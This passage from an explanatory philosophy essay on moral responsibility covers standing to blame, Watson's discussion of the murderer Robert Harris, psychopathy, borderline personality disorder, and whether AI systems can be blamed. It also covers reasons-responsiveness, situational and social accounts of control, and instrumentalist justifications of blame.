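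A protest about Nero can still have an audience. If someone proposed a statue of him, others might object in order to deny that what he did was acceptable. But it would be odd if blaming Nero were a way of addressing other people. The letter suggests a better answer, which is that Nero was the sort of person who could have understood the complaint, even though nobody can now deliver it to him.

### Standing to blame

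If Ruth let slip a secret of Daniel's and never apologised, he may answer her rebuke by asking who she is to talk. G. A. Cohen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that this kind of reply denies the critic's right to make the criticism without denying that it is sound. Philosophers say that such a critic lacks standing. A stranger who overheard the story on a train might lack standing because the matter is none of his business, and the colleague who spread the news round the office might lack it because she took part.

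R. Jay Wallace thinks that hypocrites treat their own interest in escaping blame as more important than other people's, which violates the equal standing of persons. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller similarly argue that the right to blame rests on moral equality, and that hypocrites forfeit it by implicitly rejecting that equality. Patrick Todd objects that this reasoning would disqualify too many people. If Ruth, for no good reason, is harsher with Daniel than with another friend who did exactly the same thing, she is treating them unequally, but she doesn't seem to lose the standing to blame either of them. He suggests that a hypocrite's real failing is that she isn't committed enough to the value she accuses others of neglecting.

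Other philosophers doubt that hypocrisy removes standing. Macalester Bell points out that people can also blame in petty or arrogant ways, and nobody concludes that the arrogant have lost their standing. A hypocrite's rebuke may still teach someone something. Matt King thinks the hypocrite simply ought to be attending to her own faults.

Philosophers also disagree about what standing gives a person. It may be a right to blame, so that Ruth does wrong if she blames Daniel without it. Or it may be a power to create new demands, so that without it she can tell him to apologise, but her telling him gives him no further reason to. Darwall's account fits the second view well, since it makes authority part of what a demand is.

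Since Daniel can be blameworthy even if Ruth lacks standing to blame him, anyone who explains responsibility in terms of appropriate blame must say who could appropriately do the blaming. An obvious answer is anyone who has standing. Perhaps a friend who has kept both Ruth's secrets and Daniel's would have standing even if Ruth does not.

### Small children and Robert Harris

On Watson's account, children are exempt because they lack moral understanding, which they acquire in stages. A very young child has no clear idea that other people are real in the way she is. Later she may understand hurting someone's body but not hurting their feelings, and later still she may lack the notion of reasonable regard for others. People can often improve her behaviour by showing resentment, but it still fails as a moral demand. Because this exemption depends on the child's capacities, it holds no matter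 who blames her.

It is harder to decide whether blame can address an adult who understands morality and rejects it. If addressing a demand to someone means inviting them to discuss it on the basis of shared principles, then people who reject those principles are beyond blame. This seems to imply that extreme evil exempts the evildoer, which Robert H. Wallace calls one of two "damning problems" for Strawson. Watson tests this implication on the case of Robert Harris, quoting a newspaper report at length.

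On 5 July 1978, in California, Harris and his eighteen-year-old brother wanted a car for a bank robbery. They found two sixteen-year-old friends, John Mayeski and Michael Baker, eating lunch in a parked car, and Harris forced them at gunpoint to drive to a canyon. He promised not to hurt them. As the boys walked away, he shot Mayeski in the back, chased Baker down a hill and shot him four times, then returned and shot Mayeski in the head. About fifteen minutes later he was eating the boys' hamburgers and laughing at his brother for feeling sick. He said it would be funny to dress up as policemen and tell the parents. Other inmates on death row later planned a party for the day of his execution.

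Few people who read this feel that Harris is exempt. Unlike the small child, he can understand what others demand of him, and he refuses it with contempt. Blaming him may be no more than a hopeless denunciation, but his refusal makes people angrier. Watson concludes that a target of blame must be able to understand what others demand, but need not share the community's values or be willing to discuss the blame.

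The report then describes Harris's childhood. His mother gave birth to him more than two months early, hours after his father, convinced that the child was another man's, had kicked her in a drunken rage. His father beat the children and was twice convicted of sexually assaulting his daughters. His mother came to blame Harris for her misery. When he tried to touch her she pushed him away, and once she bloodied his nose. At ten he cried at the death of Bambi's mother. At fourteen he went to a federal youth prison for stealing a car, where other inmates raped him several times and he twice cut his wrists. By adulthood he was torturing animals for fun.

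Many readers now feel torn, and Watson asks why. The history doesn't excuse Harris, since it doesn't suggest that he was any less cruel. Nor does it soften readers simply by revealing an incapacity, because his lack of compassion was already plain and had softened no one. The story also doesn't show that the murders were inevitable, though an incompatibilist might say it does. According to one of his sisters, most of the nine children managed more or less normal lives. We think "no wonder" rather than "it had to happen". Besides, if people thought he couldn't help it, they should stop resenting him, and most don't.

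Watson's explanation is that Harris was a victim who made victims of others. Sympathy for the boy and hostility to the man are each appropriate, but they do not combine into one coherent response. Readers may also be uncomfortable because they suspect that they too would have turned out cruel after such a childhood, and so feel less entitled to condemn him. This resembles a doubt about standing, since it concerns the person who blames. But it is a weak reason to withhold blame, because Harris is no less vicious if others would have become vicious too.

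Watson suggests that Harris's violence was partly a response to a moral community that had denied him the consideration it later demanded of him. If so, our hesitation to blame him comes partly from how other people had treated him, and not only from doubts about what he was able to do. It also depends on who is judging him. His sister Barbara said that she couldn't wish for his death, because she remembered a little boy begging for affection. But she also said that she would do anything to avenge her own sixteen-year-old son if someone killed him.

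In later work Watson distinguished two senses of responsibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls attributability and accountability. The murders are attributable to Harris because they express what he valued. He is accountable for them if others may fairly make demands on him and treat him harshly for failing to meet them, and that may depend on how hard his upbringing made it to respect such demands. *moral responsibility and evil* uses a similar distinction to explain why terrible crimes make us both more eager to blame the perpetrator and less sure that they are responsible. This seems to describe the conflict about Harris fairly, but it doesn't settle how harshly anyone may treat him.

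### Psychopathy and borderline personality disorder

Psychopathy is a lasting pattern of callousness, with little guilt or concern for others. Philosophers usually discuss an extreme version, a person who knows what other people call wrong but cannot see why it should matter. Suppose Daniel is like this. He knows that betraying confidences makes people angry, as a tourist knows which gestures offend the locals. Watson and Darwall should both say that Ruth cannot properly address a demand to him. McKenna goes further and holds that a sufficiently impaired person cannot even make the first move in the conversation, because nothing he does has the moral meaning that blame responds to. Neil Levy and David Shoemaker likewise argue that someone who cannot understand a norm may fail to respect others but cannot *dis*respect them.

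The protest view supports the opposite conclusion. Talbert and others hold that people are responsible for whatever expresses their judgments, even if they can't recognise moral reasons. Daniel judged that Ruth's privacy was worth less than an amusing story, and she can object to that even if the objection means nothing to him. A dog that dug up her letters would have made no such judgment. On Scanlon's account, too, Ruth has reason to revise her friendship with Daniel, if they were ever friends.

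These views conflict less than they seem to. Ruth can reject the way he treated her, and others can hear her do it, without assuming that he could have taken her complaint to heart. But if she adds that he should have known better, she is assuming that he could have. Watson later allowed that even a severely impaired person can do the kind of wrong that is relevant to blame, though he still doubted that such a person is accountable for it.

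People with borderline personality disorder have unstable moods and relationships, often fear being abandoned, and may find anger hard to control. Baehni (2025), in *Borderline personality disorder and moral responsibility*, asks how far they are responsible for aggressive outbursts. She cites a study of 117 young women, two-thirds of whom reported aggressive urges, threats or behaviour at least once in three weeks. The researchers recruited women with a recent history of aggression, so we can't infer from this how common such episodes are among people with the disorder generally.

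Baehni rejects the idea that the outbursts come from a lack of empathy. She reports findings that people with the disorder are, if anything, more sensitive to others' feelings than most, so they notice slight hostility that others miss and sometimes perceive it where there is none. They may take a late reply to a text message as a sign that a relationship is ending. A patient who is certain that a nurse wants to hurt her may see her own anger as self-defence. So she may not fully understand what she is doing, and her impulsiveness may also reduce her control. Baehni thinks that people with the disorder can have some indirect control over their beliefs and actions, but that the conditions for it are rarely met. She concludes that they are responsible for their aggression, but to a lesser degree than other people.

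These patients can grasp the moral demand that blame makes, and many of them feel blame acutely. Their responsibility is reduced because their knowledge and control are limited. Who should blame them also depends on the relationship, even though the patient's capacities are the same in each. A therapist may treat a patient as responsible without blaming her, as some clinicians deliberately do, while her husband may have a complaint that the therapist does not share.

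Exempting people also has a drawback. If the staff on a ward treat everything an angry patient says as a symptom, they will miss the times when a nurse really was careless. Baehni avoids exempting these patients wholesale by speaking of degrees.

### Artificial systems

Some philosophers apply the same tests to machines. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) ask what is missing when a system that acts with little human supervision causes harm. They object to the usual answer, that nobody could foresee or control what it did, because the same is often true of people. A doctor who misses a diagnosis may have no idea why, but she must still answer for it. Holding her to account works because both she and the patient are vulnerable. He may lose his health, she may lose her reputation or livelihood, and his anger can move her to remorse. The patient might instead upload his test results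 to a program that returns the wrong diagnosis, with a professional checking only samples of its output. His anger cannot affect the program, and the people behind it are too many and too scattered for any of them to be in the doctor's position.

*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) argues that some robots could be responsible, because our practice of holding people responsible requires less of them than philosophers suppose. Nobody can observe another person's reasons directly, so praise and blame mostly shape behaviour. If a man breaks a promise to help his friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match, his friend's resentment makes breaking promises unpleasant but doesn't teach him why promises matter. A robot that reliably followed moral rules would therefore meet the standard people actually apply to one another.

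Vallor and Vierkant answer that blame is meant to develop agents who understand moral reasons, and that a machine's good behaviour depends on the understanding of the people who design, use and regulate it. Excuses are another difficulty for Gogoshin, because Ruth would stop resenting Daniel if she learned that he had made an honest mistake, even though his words were the same. People have to infer each other's motives from behaviour, but they still care about the motives.

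People already have such feelings towards machines. Between June and October 2025, de Ruiter interviewed eleven people who considered an AI companion important in their lives (*Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, 2026). Six used Replika and five used ChatGPT. Each gave two interviews, three to eight weeks apart. Eight described the relationship as romantic and three as a friendship.

De Ruiter found that participants moved back and forth between treating their AI companion as someone and treating it as a program. Chloe had not meant to fall in love with what she called a tool. When it produced a hurtful reply, she asked whether it really saw her that way, instead of pressing the button for another answer. Sabrina put her companion's memory lapses down to programming, so she made allowances for them that she would not have made for her husband's. Lisa felt guilty about ordering ChatGPT,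 which she considered a friend, to summarise an article. The study had few participants, all of whom valued these relationships, so it can't show how common such reactions are.

Having these feelings does not show that they are fitting. Michael Smith describes a careful driver who kills a child who runs into the road. The driver may feel guilty and the parents may resent him, even if they all know that he did nothing wrong. *Once More to the Limits of Evil* accordingly describes the study of responsibility as a search for the conditions under which resentment is fitting. Chloe's resentment would be fitting only if the reply had expressed some real disregard for her, and her hurt is not evidence that it did. De Ruiter adds that a companion can produce an apology but still seems incapable of the remorse that resentment seeks. But the people who design companions to arouse strong feelings can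 feel remorse, and users who think they have been badly treated could address a complaint to them.

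## Does control belong to the person alone or also to the person's surroundings?

Baehni thinks people with borderline personality disorder are less responsible for their outbursts partly because they have less control. But how much control someone has can depend on who is with them. A patient who would send a furious message when alone may delete it when a calm friend is sitting beside her. Most philosophers would say the friend helps her use a capacity that is entirely her own. Those who defend stronger versions of the capacity claim think she may be able to stop herself only when the friend is there, or even that the friend is part of the capacity.

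### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known account that places the capacity inside the person. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, introduces it with two drives. In the first, he turns right in a working car when he could have turned left. In the second, he turns right the same way, but the steering has a fault he doesn't know about, and the car would have gone right even if he had tried to go left. He has guidance control of both cars because he steers them to the right, rather than causing the turn by sneezing, for example. He also has regulative control of the working car, which includes the power to make it go somewhere else. Fischer holds that responsibility requires only guidance control.

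The driver of the faulty car could at least have tried to turn left. Harry Frankfurt meant to remove even that alternative in his example of Jones, who decides for his own reasons while Black stands ready to interfere with his deliberations. Critics say that Jones still has some alternative unless the example assumes determinism. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, replies that the remaining alternatives may be too slight to matter. He imagines a man who is not responsible because he has no alternatives, then adds one, that the man might have blushed involuntarily and so prompted a neurosurgeon to intervene. Fischer compares the idea that this addition makes the man responsible to a belief in alchemy. He offers the argument as plausible, not as a proof. It also leaves open whether determinism undermines responsibility for some other reason, as Pereboom thinks it does.

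Frankfurt's example shows why Fischer and Ravizza talk about mechanisms. Even with a strong reason to decide differently, Jones would have done the same thing, because Black would have made him. If we test Jones's control this way, he seems to lack it, yet nothing was wrong with how he actually reached his decision. Fischer and Ravizza therefore apply the test to the mechanism that produced the act, by which Fischer means roughly the way the act came about. For Jones, this was ordinary deliberation. If he had deliberated without interference and with a strong enough reason to decide differently, he would presumably have done so.

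If responsibility required a mechanism that responds to every sufficient reason, nobody would be responsible for acting against their better judgement, and Daniel could excuse himself by saying he knew he ought to keep quiet. But *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains that responding to just one reason isn't enough. A shoplifter might put the goods back if he learned that the shopkeeper had one sick child, but not if she had two. He responds to a reason, but in such an odd pattern that he doesn't seem to understand why he shouldn't steal. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns.

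Fischer and Ravizza solve this by requiring more receptivity to reasons than reactivity to them. A mechanism is *receptive* if it allows the person to recognise reasons, and it must do this in an intelligible pattern that includes some moral reasons. It is *reactive* if it leads the person to choose in line with the reasons they recognise, and it needs to do this in only one possible situation. Fischer and Ravizza say that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that someone who can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any, however hard that may be in practice.

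The philosopher Alfred Mele objects that this account requires too little for responsibility. In his example, Fred has such severe agoraphobia that he has not left his house for ten years. Fred would run outside if the house were on fire, so on this account he is responsible for staying in. Fischer is open to a stricter requirement, though he does not say exactly how strict. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues that responsibility requires a much more regular response to reasons.

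The mechanism must also be the person's own, since otherwise someone acting under hypnosis might count as being in control. Fischer and Ravizza say that people make their mechanisms their own by taking responsibility for them, usually as they grow up. They must see that their choices make a difference, accept that they are fair targets of the reactive attitudes, and base this view of themselves on the evidence. Children presumably learn from the people who thank them and tell them off that they are fair targets, so this account of inner control also involves other people.

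The account probably does not need the requirement that people see themselves as fair targets of reactive attitudes such as blame. Another of Mele's characters, Phil, seems fully responsible until a philosopher influences him and he stops seeing himself as a fair target. It would be strange if he could escape blame in this way. Fischer is willing to drop this requirement and keep the other two, and he thinks the main parts of the theory would survive. A person's upbringing would then matter only because it produced capacities that the person now has on their own.

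### A nurse on the night shift

An invented example helps compare this account with the social ones. Helen is a nurse who has to turn a bedridden patient every few hours to prevent sores, and she is often tempted to skip it. When she has colleagues on the ward, she responds to his need and turns him on nine out of ten such occasions. When she is alone at night, she does so on three out of ten. She always knows that he needs turning, and she isn't afraid that her colleagues will report her. Their presence just keeps her attention on his need. One night, when she is alone, she doesn't turn him, and by morning he has a sore.

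On Fischer and Ravizza's account, Helen is responsible. She recognises the reason and reacts to it three times in ten, when once would be enough. Her better record in company makes no difference. It would matter if she *never* turned the patient when she was alone. We would then have to ask whether she uses the same mechanism, or way of reasoning, alone as in company. If she does, her record among colleagues shows what that mechanism can do. Fischer relies on intuition to tell when two mechanisms are the same, but he assumes only that we have intuitions about clear cases, and this case isn't clear. If having colleagues nearby changes the mechanism, her control depends on who is there even on this account.

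Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, extend Fischer and Ravizza's account so that people can be more or less responsible. Such an extension could make Helen less responsible for what she does alone. If we raised the threshold for reactivity to, say, one occasion in two, she would meet it in company but not alone. We would then have to decide whether to judge her by how she responds in the setting where she acted or in general.

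### Capacities that vary with the setting

Manuel Vargas judges people by how they respond in the setting where they act, a view he calls circumstantialism in *Building Better Beings* (2013). As Holroyd explains it, the capacity to respond to moral reasons is a relation between a person and their circumstances, and it is made up of several abilities. Noticing that someone is upset, arguing that one has a duty and recognising a right may require different abilities, and a setting can impair one without affecting the others.

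In *Situationism and Moral Responsibility*, Vargas (2013) accepts that research on the power of situations threatens accounts based on reasons-responsiveness. He thinks these accounts can largely meet the threat, but only by giving up some familiar assumptions about responsible agency. One of his examples is stereotype threat, in which reminding people of a stereotype about their group causes stress that makes them perform worse. Psychologists dispute how large this effect is, but his general point doesn't depend on it.

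For Vargas, a person has the capacity to respond to moral considerations in a given context if they would do so in a suitable proportion of relevantly similar situations. He decides what proportion is suitable, and how similar the situations must be, by asking which standard would most help actual people recognise moral considerations and act on them. This is a little like the legal alcohol limit for drivers. Whether a driver is over the limit depends on how much alcohol is in her blood, but legislators set the limit by considering what will make the roads safer.

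Knowing that Helen responds three times in ten isn't enough to tell whether she is responsible for what she did while alone. She is responsible if a standard she meets would do more to make nurses attentive at night than a stricter one would. This seems likely, since nurses often work alone and hospitals have good reason to expect care from them when they do. If the stricter standard would work better, she falls short of it. Vargas would then say that she isn't a responsible agent in this setting when it comes to this duty, rather than that she is a responsible agent with an excuse.

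It is odd that the amount of control Helen needed that night depends on what would improve nurses in general. If hospitals found a better way to make nurses attentive, the standard might change, and she could gain or lose responsibility even though nothing about her or her ward had changed. Vargas can answer that some threshold is necessary, and that nothing in Helen's psychology determines whether three in ten is enough.

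### Sensitivity to an audience

Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit think that other people can extend the range of reasons a person can respond to. Holroyd calls their view scaffolded responsiveness and says they compare this capacity to an immune system, which fights diseases it already recognises and can develop defences against new ones. People respond directly to some reasons and can become sensitive to others, largely through an audience, meaning people, present or anticipated, whose judgements of their conduct matter to them. Daniel may not see for himself why a colleague's divorce is private, but he may see it once he imagines telling Ruth that he has talked about it.

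On this view Helen is probably responsible for what she did alone. She cares what her colleagues think, and she can ask herself what they would say if they found the patient unturned. Because this sensitivity is part of her capacity, the nine occasions in ten are also evidence of what she can do at night. But the three in ten must already include any benefit she gets from imagining her colleagues. McGeer and Pettit therefore have to say that Helen often fails to use a capacity she has, not that imagining an audience makes up for the lack of a real one.

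Imagining her colleagues' opinion won't help Helen if they all think that turning patients is a waste of time. Holroyd suggests that a person's prospective audience could include people she is unlikely ever to meet, such as critics who have seen something her own circle misses. On that interpretation, the villagers who blame Agnes for a fever have the capacity to do better if an outsider could have made them see why blaming her is unfair.

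This makes many more people responsible, but it also makes the view less social. If the people who could correct the villagers need not be near them, the villagers have only a disposition to learn from correction, which Fischer and Ravizza could count as a feature of the individual. The villagers' control depends on other people in a stronger sense only if we count just the audience they actually have.

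### Holroyd's comparison

Holroyd compares the views of Vargas and McGeer by considering two men who don't realise they are doing anything wrong. Bert, a philosopher writing in the second half of the twentieth century, uses "he" for people in general, as nearly everyone around him does, and has never thought of this as a moral matter. Alfred is drawing up a shortlist for a philosophy job. Unconscious bias makes the white men's CVs look better to him, so he lists only white men and believes he has picked the best candidates.

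Vargas's view suggests that neither man is a responsible agent in his situation. Vargas argues that people are not at present responsible for acts that result from implicit bias, because too few of them know about it or how to reduce it, and because blame may provoke hostility. Holroyd defends a version of scaffolded responsiveness on which both men may be responsible, because other people could have made them sensitive to what they missed.

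Holroyd defends this version partly by arguing that holding people responsible can make them more sensitive. In one study that Holroyd cites, people expressed less bias after someone confronted them about it. In another, which Holroyd helped to carry out, blame didn't increase people's implicit bias, but it didn't reduce it more than a neutral conversation did either. The people blamed did express stronger intentions to change. These results count against Vargas's worry about hostility. They give less support to the claim that Alfred had enough control, since he may be able to learn from a rebuke next week even if he could not have done better when he read the CVs.

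Holroyd gives two replies to this objection. The first is that when people reproach Alfred or feel disappointed in him, they are responding to what he failed to do, not just giving him information for next time. That is a fair description of reproach, but the objection is that the reproach may be undeserved. The second reply is that Vargas can't press the objection, because his own standard of control depends on what would foster moral sensitivity. This may work against Vargas, but Fischer and Ravizza could still ask what Alfred's reasoning was like at the time.

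Holroyd also argues that circumstantialism may imply that people are hardly ever responsible, since they nearly always miss some moral consideration. But Bert can fail to see the problem with his use of pronouns and still see why he shouldn't steal a student's ideas. He would then be responsible for stealing them, even if he isn't responsible for the pronouns.

Holroyd's distinction between having a capacity and exercising it causes more trouble for Vargas. Vargas sees little gain in saying that Helen keeps her capacity when she is alone and merely finds it harder to use, because her ability to *use* it then varies with the setting. Holroyd replies that the distinction still matters, because someone who has a capacity but fails to exercise it remains a responsible agent. That seems right about Helen. Working alone may partly excuse her, but it would be strange to treat her as if, like a small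 child, she were not a responsible agent.

Bert and Alfred could be responsible without being blameworthy. Holroyd points out that other responses may suit people like them better, such as the disappointment that Miranda Fricker describes. We can be disappointed that someone did not see further even if seeing further would have been very hard.

### Agents made of several people

Neil Levy goes further than McGeer or Vargas. In *Socializing Responsibility*, he criticizes philosophers for assuming that an agent is a single human being and then asking whether that being responds to reasons. He proposes to look for responsiveness first and identify the agent by where we find it. The idea builds on the extended mind hypothesis of Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that something outside the body, such as a notebook, can play the same role in someone's thinking as a process in the brain,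 and should then count as part of the mind. Levy argues that other people and institutions can play this role too. He reinterprets Pereboom's story about Plum and the neuroscientists in the same way.

Suppose that on Helen's ward one nurse keeps track of the time, another reads the charts and another moves the patients. None of them knows enough to see when a patient is in danger, but together they respond reliably to what patients need. On Levy's view, the team may be an agent responsible for how it treats patients, even though no member is. He thinks people can hold such an agent to account, as they already do with companies and nations, for instance by demanding compensation or breaking it up. He admits that this is difficult if the group dissolves before anyone thinks of blaming it, but adds that individuals can also die before anyone blames them.

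On the night when Helen leaves her patient, her colleagues aren't there, so she and they don't form a larger agent. If responding three times in ten is too little for responsibility, then she is not responsible. The hospital may be, if someone there decided to leave her on her own and the hospital is organised enough to count as an agent. If the hospital isn't responsible either, perhaps nobody is. Levy insists that failing to find a collective to blame doesn't make an individual responsible.

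### Part of the capacity, or only a cause of it?

The main objection to these accounts is that something can support a capacity without being part of it. Helen may also be more attentive after a cup of coffee, but nobody thinks the coffee is part of her self-control, and the objection treats her colleagues the same way. Krause, in *Agency*, observes that many people accept that social factors condition agency but few accept that they help to constitute it. Agule (2017), in *Responsibility, Reasons-responsiveness, and History*, similarly accepts that a person's history can explain why they have or lack the capacity to respond to reasons, and can be good evidence of whether they have it, but he argues that their responsibility depends only on the capacities they have when they act. Someone who accepts this could also say that Helen's colleagues affect her state of mind without being part of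 it.

Vargas could reply that Helen's capacity to respond in a given setting may be a relation between her and the setting, so it is a mistake to ask where the capacity is located. Weight is a relation of this kind. An astronaut weighs less on the moon than on Earth although nothing in her body has changed. But the astronaut also has a mass, which stays the same and helps explain what she would weigh anywhere. A defender of the inner view can say that Helen likewise has a stable psychological make-up, which explains how she behaves both in company and alone, and that this is what we judge when we blame her.

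It isn't obvious whether responsibility depends on what a person can do in general or on what she can do in the situation. If a strong swimmer fails to save a child because someone has tied her to a chair, she is not to blame. So the situation must count for something. A defender of the inner view can agree, and say that the ropes took away the swimmer's opportunity but not her capacity. Both sides then excuse her and disagree mostly about how to describe the excuse. They disagree about more in Helen's case, because nobody tied her down and her difficulty was in what she could bring herself to do.

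Levy would answer by appealing to function. If a colleague who says "Isn't he due?" does what Helen's memory does on a better night, it seems arbitrary to count the memory as part of her control but not the colleague, just because the memory is inside her head. This also suggests how the colleague differs from coffee, which keeps Helen awake whatever the patient needs, while the colleague speaks up because the patient needs turning.

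But that makes the colleague look like another nurse doing her job well rather than part of Helen. If they both forgot, the patient could complain about each of them. Levy accepts that a group and some of its members can both be responsible. But when all the members can answer for themselves, it is hard to see what adding a larger agent gains us. The idea is more useful for groups like the team of nurses who each see only part of what they are doing together.

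The objection therefore counts quite strongly against the claim that Helen's colleagues are part of her capacity, but only slightly against the claim that she needs them to maintain it. Whether they are part of that capacity or a cause of it, she has less control when her manager takes them away, and the manager may have to answer for that.

### Who gets self-control and knowledge?

Levy suspects that few groups are organised enough to be responsible agents. He is more concerned with how institutions share out the things individuals need to act well. He notes that self-control correlates with socio-economic status, so people with little money find temptation harder to resist on average. They also tend to have more to gain from crime and less to lose. Society puts them in this position, then blames and punishes them when they give in. Levy calls this a "double dose of unfairness", and thinks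 that constant talk of personal responsibility makes it harder to pass policies that would share resources more equally.

A correlation does not show that any particular offender had too little self-control to be responsible. On Fischer and Ravizza's undemanding test of reactivity, nearly everyone has enough. Vargas (2018), in *The Social Constitution of Agency and Responsibility*, notes that it seems callous to say that oppression never affects how culpable someone is, but disrespectful to the oppressed to say that it always removes their culpability. It may be better to say that some people have to try much harder than others to do the same thing, and to blame them less when they fail. The same reasoning applies to praise. At a well-staffed hospital, a nurse no better than Helen may hardly ever leave a patient unturned, but she deserves little credit for that.

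Levy makes a similar argument about knowledge. Before the mid-1980s, doctors did not treat peptic ulcers with antibiotics because researchers had not yet established that bacteria cause the ulcers. The doctors failed to prevent much harm, but they were not to blame. An ordinary doctor could hardly have made the discovery alone, since she sees too few patients with the condition, they differ in too many ways, and she can't give half of them a placebo. Most people depend on others in this way for nearly everything they know. Even scientists depend on one another, and Levy mentions a physics paper with more than 5,000 authors. Well-equipped nineteenth-century expeditions failed in the Arctic because they lacked the knowledge, built up over generations, that allowed indigenous people to flourish there.

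People therefore have to rely on what others tell them, and they learn from others whom to trust. They can do this as carefully as anyone could expect and still acquire terrible beliefs. The philosopher Allen Buchanan grew up in the American South in the 1950s and 1960s, where his family, pastor and teachers taught him to regard black people as subhuman. He came to recognise these falsehoods because he was lucky enough to leave. Levy thinks someone who stayed might not be responsible for racist acts based on what he had learned. The same might be true of villagers whose parents taught them that a widow's envy makes children ill.

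Many philosophers reply that such ignorance is usually the person's own fault. Levy holds that it is their fault only if they passed up what they recognised as a genuine opportunity to test their beliefs. This seems too lenient, because people who profit from a belief have a motive not to recognise such opportunities. A slaveholder who sees a mother weep when he sells her child has evidence in front of him, whether or not he recognises it as a chance to test his beliefs.

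Alfred never recognised a chance to check his judgement of the CVs, so by Levy's standard he is not culpable for his ignorance. Holroyd thinks he may still be responsible, though perhaps disappointment is a more fitting response than blame. Both philosophers reject a purely inner account of control, but they can reach opposite verdicts on Alfred because Levy considers what his surroundings kept from him and Holroyd considers what other people could have helped him to see.

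Levy is a responsibility sceptic, but he sets that view aside here and addresses people who think blame is sometimes deserved. He wants them to pay less attention to individuals who hold false beliefs and more to the institutions that spread them. He criticises newspapers and broadcasters, for instance, for giving people who deny climate change nearly as much space as scientists, although about 97% of the relevant experts agree that humans are causing it. Such institutions could change their rules whether or not an institution can be blamed. Reform doesn't have to replace blame. For example, a hospital can put a second nurse on the night shift, and the patient's family can still ask Helen why she left him.

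## Is blaming justified by its effects, and could we do without it?

When the family ask Helen why she left her patient, they may hope that she will take better care of the next one. Instrumentalism, also called the moral influence theory, holds that such improvements are what justify blame. Strawson's optimists held a simple form of this view that few philosophers now accept. More recent versions avoid some of its faults and make it reasonable to ask whether something other than blame would work better.

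### Schlick and Smart

Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle of philosophers, argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible for an act means asking whom to punish for it. He thought of punishment as education, which gives the wrongdoer a motive not to repeat the act and others a motive not to copy it. He wrote that the idea of punishment as repayment for a past wrong "ought no longer to be defended in cultivated society" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On his view, the responsible person is the one whose motives punishment can usefully change. A dead great-grandparent who passed on a vicious temperament may have helped to cause the crime, but he is not responsible for it, because punishment can no longer change his motives.

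J. J. C. Smart defended a similar view in 1961. Jefferson (2019), in *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited*, quotes his example of two schoolboys who neglect their work. One is lazy, and threats or promises can get him to work. The other, Tommy, is in Smart's word "stupid", and nothing the schoolmaster says will make any difference. So there is a point in holding the lazy boy responsible, but not Tommy. This is true even if determinism is, because threats can be among the causes of what the lazy boy does next.

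Campbell (1951), in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, replied that this is not what people mean by responsibility. Besides his point about animals, he noted that we hold people responsible long after they have died. We make allowances for an offender who had a terrible upbringing, though we have no reason to think punishment affects him more or less than it affects anyone else. We also sometimes want to discourage a person we don't blame. Campbell imagines a sincere but muddle-headed man who suffers greatly to do what he thinks is his duty and endangers the public by doing it. Most of us would let the authorities try to change his motives, but we wouldn't call him wicked.

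A more serious objection concerns innocent people. Suppose Helen did turn her patient, and a faulty mattress caused the sore. Her manager knows this, but he also knows that reprimanding her in public will make the other nurses more careful. If good effects justify blame, he seems justified in blaming her. R. Jay Wallace objects that blame is directed at the particular person who did wrong, whereas someone who blames for the sake of good outcomes must consider everybody the blame might influence.

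Even when the person is guilty, good effects look like the wrong kind of reason for resentment. If someone offers you money to believe that it is raining, you have a reason to want the belief but no evidence of rain. Similarly, if resentment would improve Daniel, Ruth has a reason to want to resent him, or to pretend that she does, but this doesn't show that he did anything to resent. Stephen Darwall thinks that every moral demand involves authority, and he applies the same point to it. As Miller (2014) explains Darwall's argument in *"Freedom and Resentment" and Consequentialism*, a reason to want to have the authority to make a demand is not a reason to believe that you have it.

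### Justifying the practice as a whole

Recent instrumentalists reply that effects have to justify only the practice of blaming and its rules, not each act of blame. A referee awards a penalty because a defender handled the ball, even if the rules were written to make matches exciting. In the same way, Ruth can blame Daniel for what he did, and stop if he has an excuse, without thinking about effects.

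Vargas argues, in what he calls the agency cultivation model, that praise and blame are justified because, over time, they make people better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them. Smart's schoolmaster could be satisfied with a boy who worked only out of fear, but Vargas wants people to understand for themselves why they should behave well. He accepts that Ruth's indignation may influence nobody on a given occasion, but thinks it is still justified if the system works better because such attitudes are common.

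This gives Helen's manager less excuse for his reprimand, since the practice has a rule against blaming people for what they didn't do. Nurses would probably learn little about what they owe their patients if managers blamed them at random. But a practice that permitted an occasional secret injustice might produce slightly better nurses. Vargas can rule out such a practice by adding an independent principle of fairness, but then the justification for blaming no longer comes entirely from its effects.

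Jefferson gives effects a larger role, using them to define a responsible agent as someone whose moral agency can develop or continue through other people holding them responsible. Children are partly responsible on this account, and become more so as they learn to understand moral reasons. Someone who could never learn from blame, as some philosophers believe of psychopaths, isn't morally responsible, though we can still call him callous and threaten him with sanctions. Jefferson also concludes that dead people, strictly speaking, are no longer blameworthy, although they were while they lived. She allows that we may still condemn them, partly because living people care about their own reputations after death.

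Tommy is a harder case for her. He isn't responsible for his poor work, because blame can't improve him, but scolding him might teach the rest of the class to work harder. The schoolmaster would then be using him for other children's moral education. Jefferson recognises this danger and argues that, in practice, blaming people who aren't responsible doesn't improve anyone else's moral agency. This is plausible if the class can see that Tommy is doing his best, but if they think he is lazy, scolding him might make them work harder.

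She replies to the objection about the wrong kind of reason that blame involves two questions. The first is whether Daniel acted with ill will, which we answer by looking back at what he did and why. The second is what reaction is appropriate to ill will, and she thinks the answer depends on what our reactions do for relationships and for moral development. Someone who believes in desert will say that ill will merits resentment regardless of what resentment achieves.

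The reply shows how Ruth can blame Daniel for the right kind of reason, but it is less helpful against a responsibility sceptic. If Pereboom asks whether anyone deserves blame, we don't answer him by saying that people benefit from a practice of treating each other as if they deserved it.

### Was Strawson a consequentialist?

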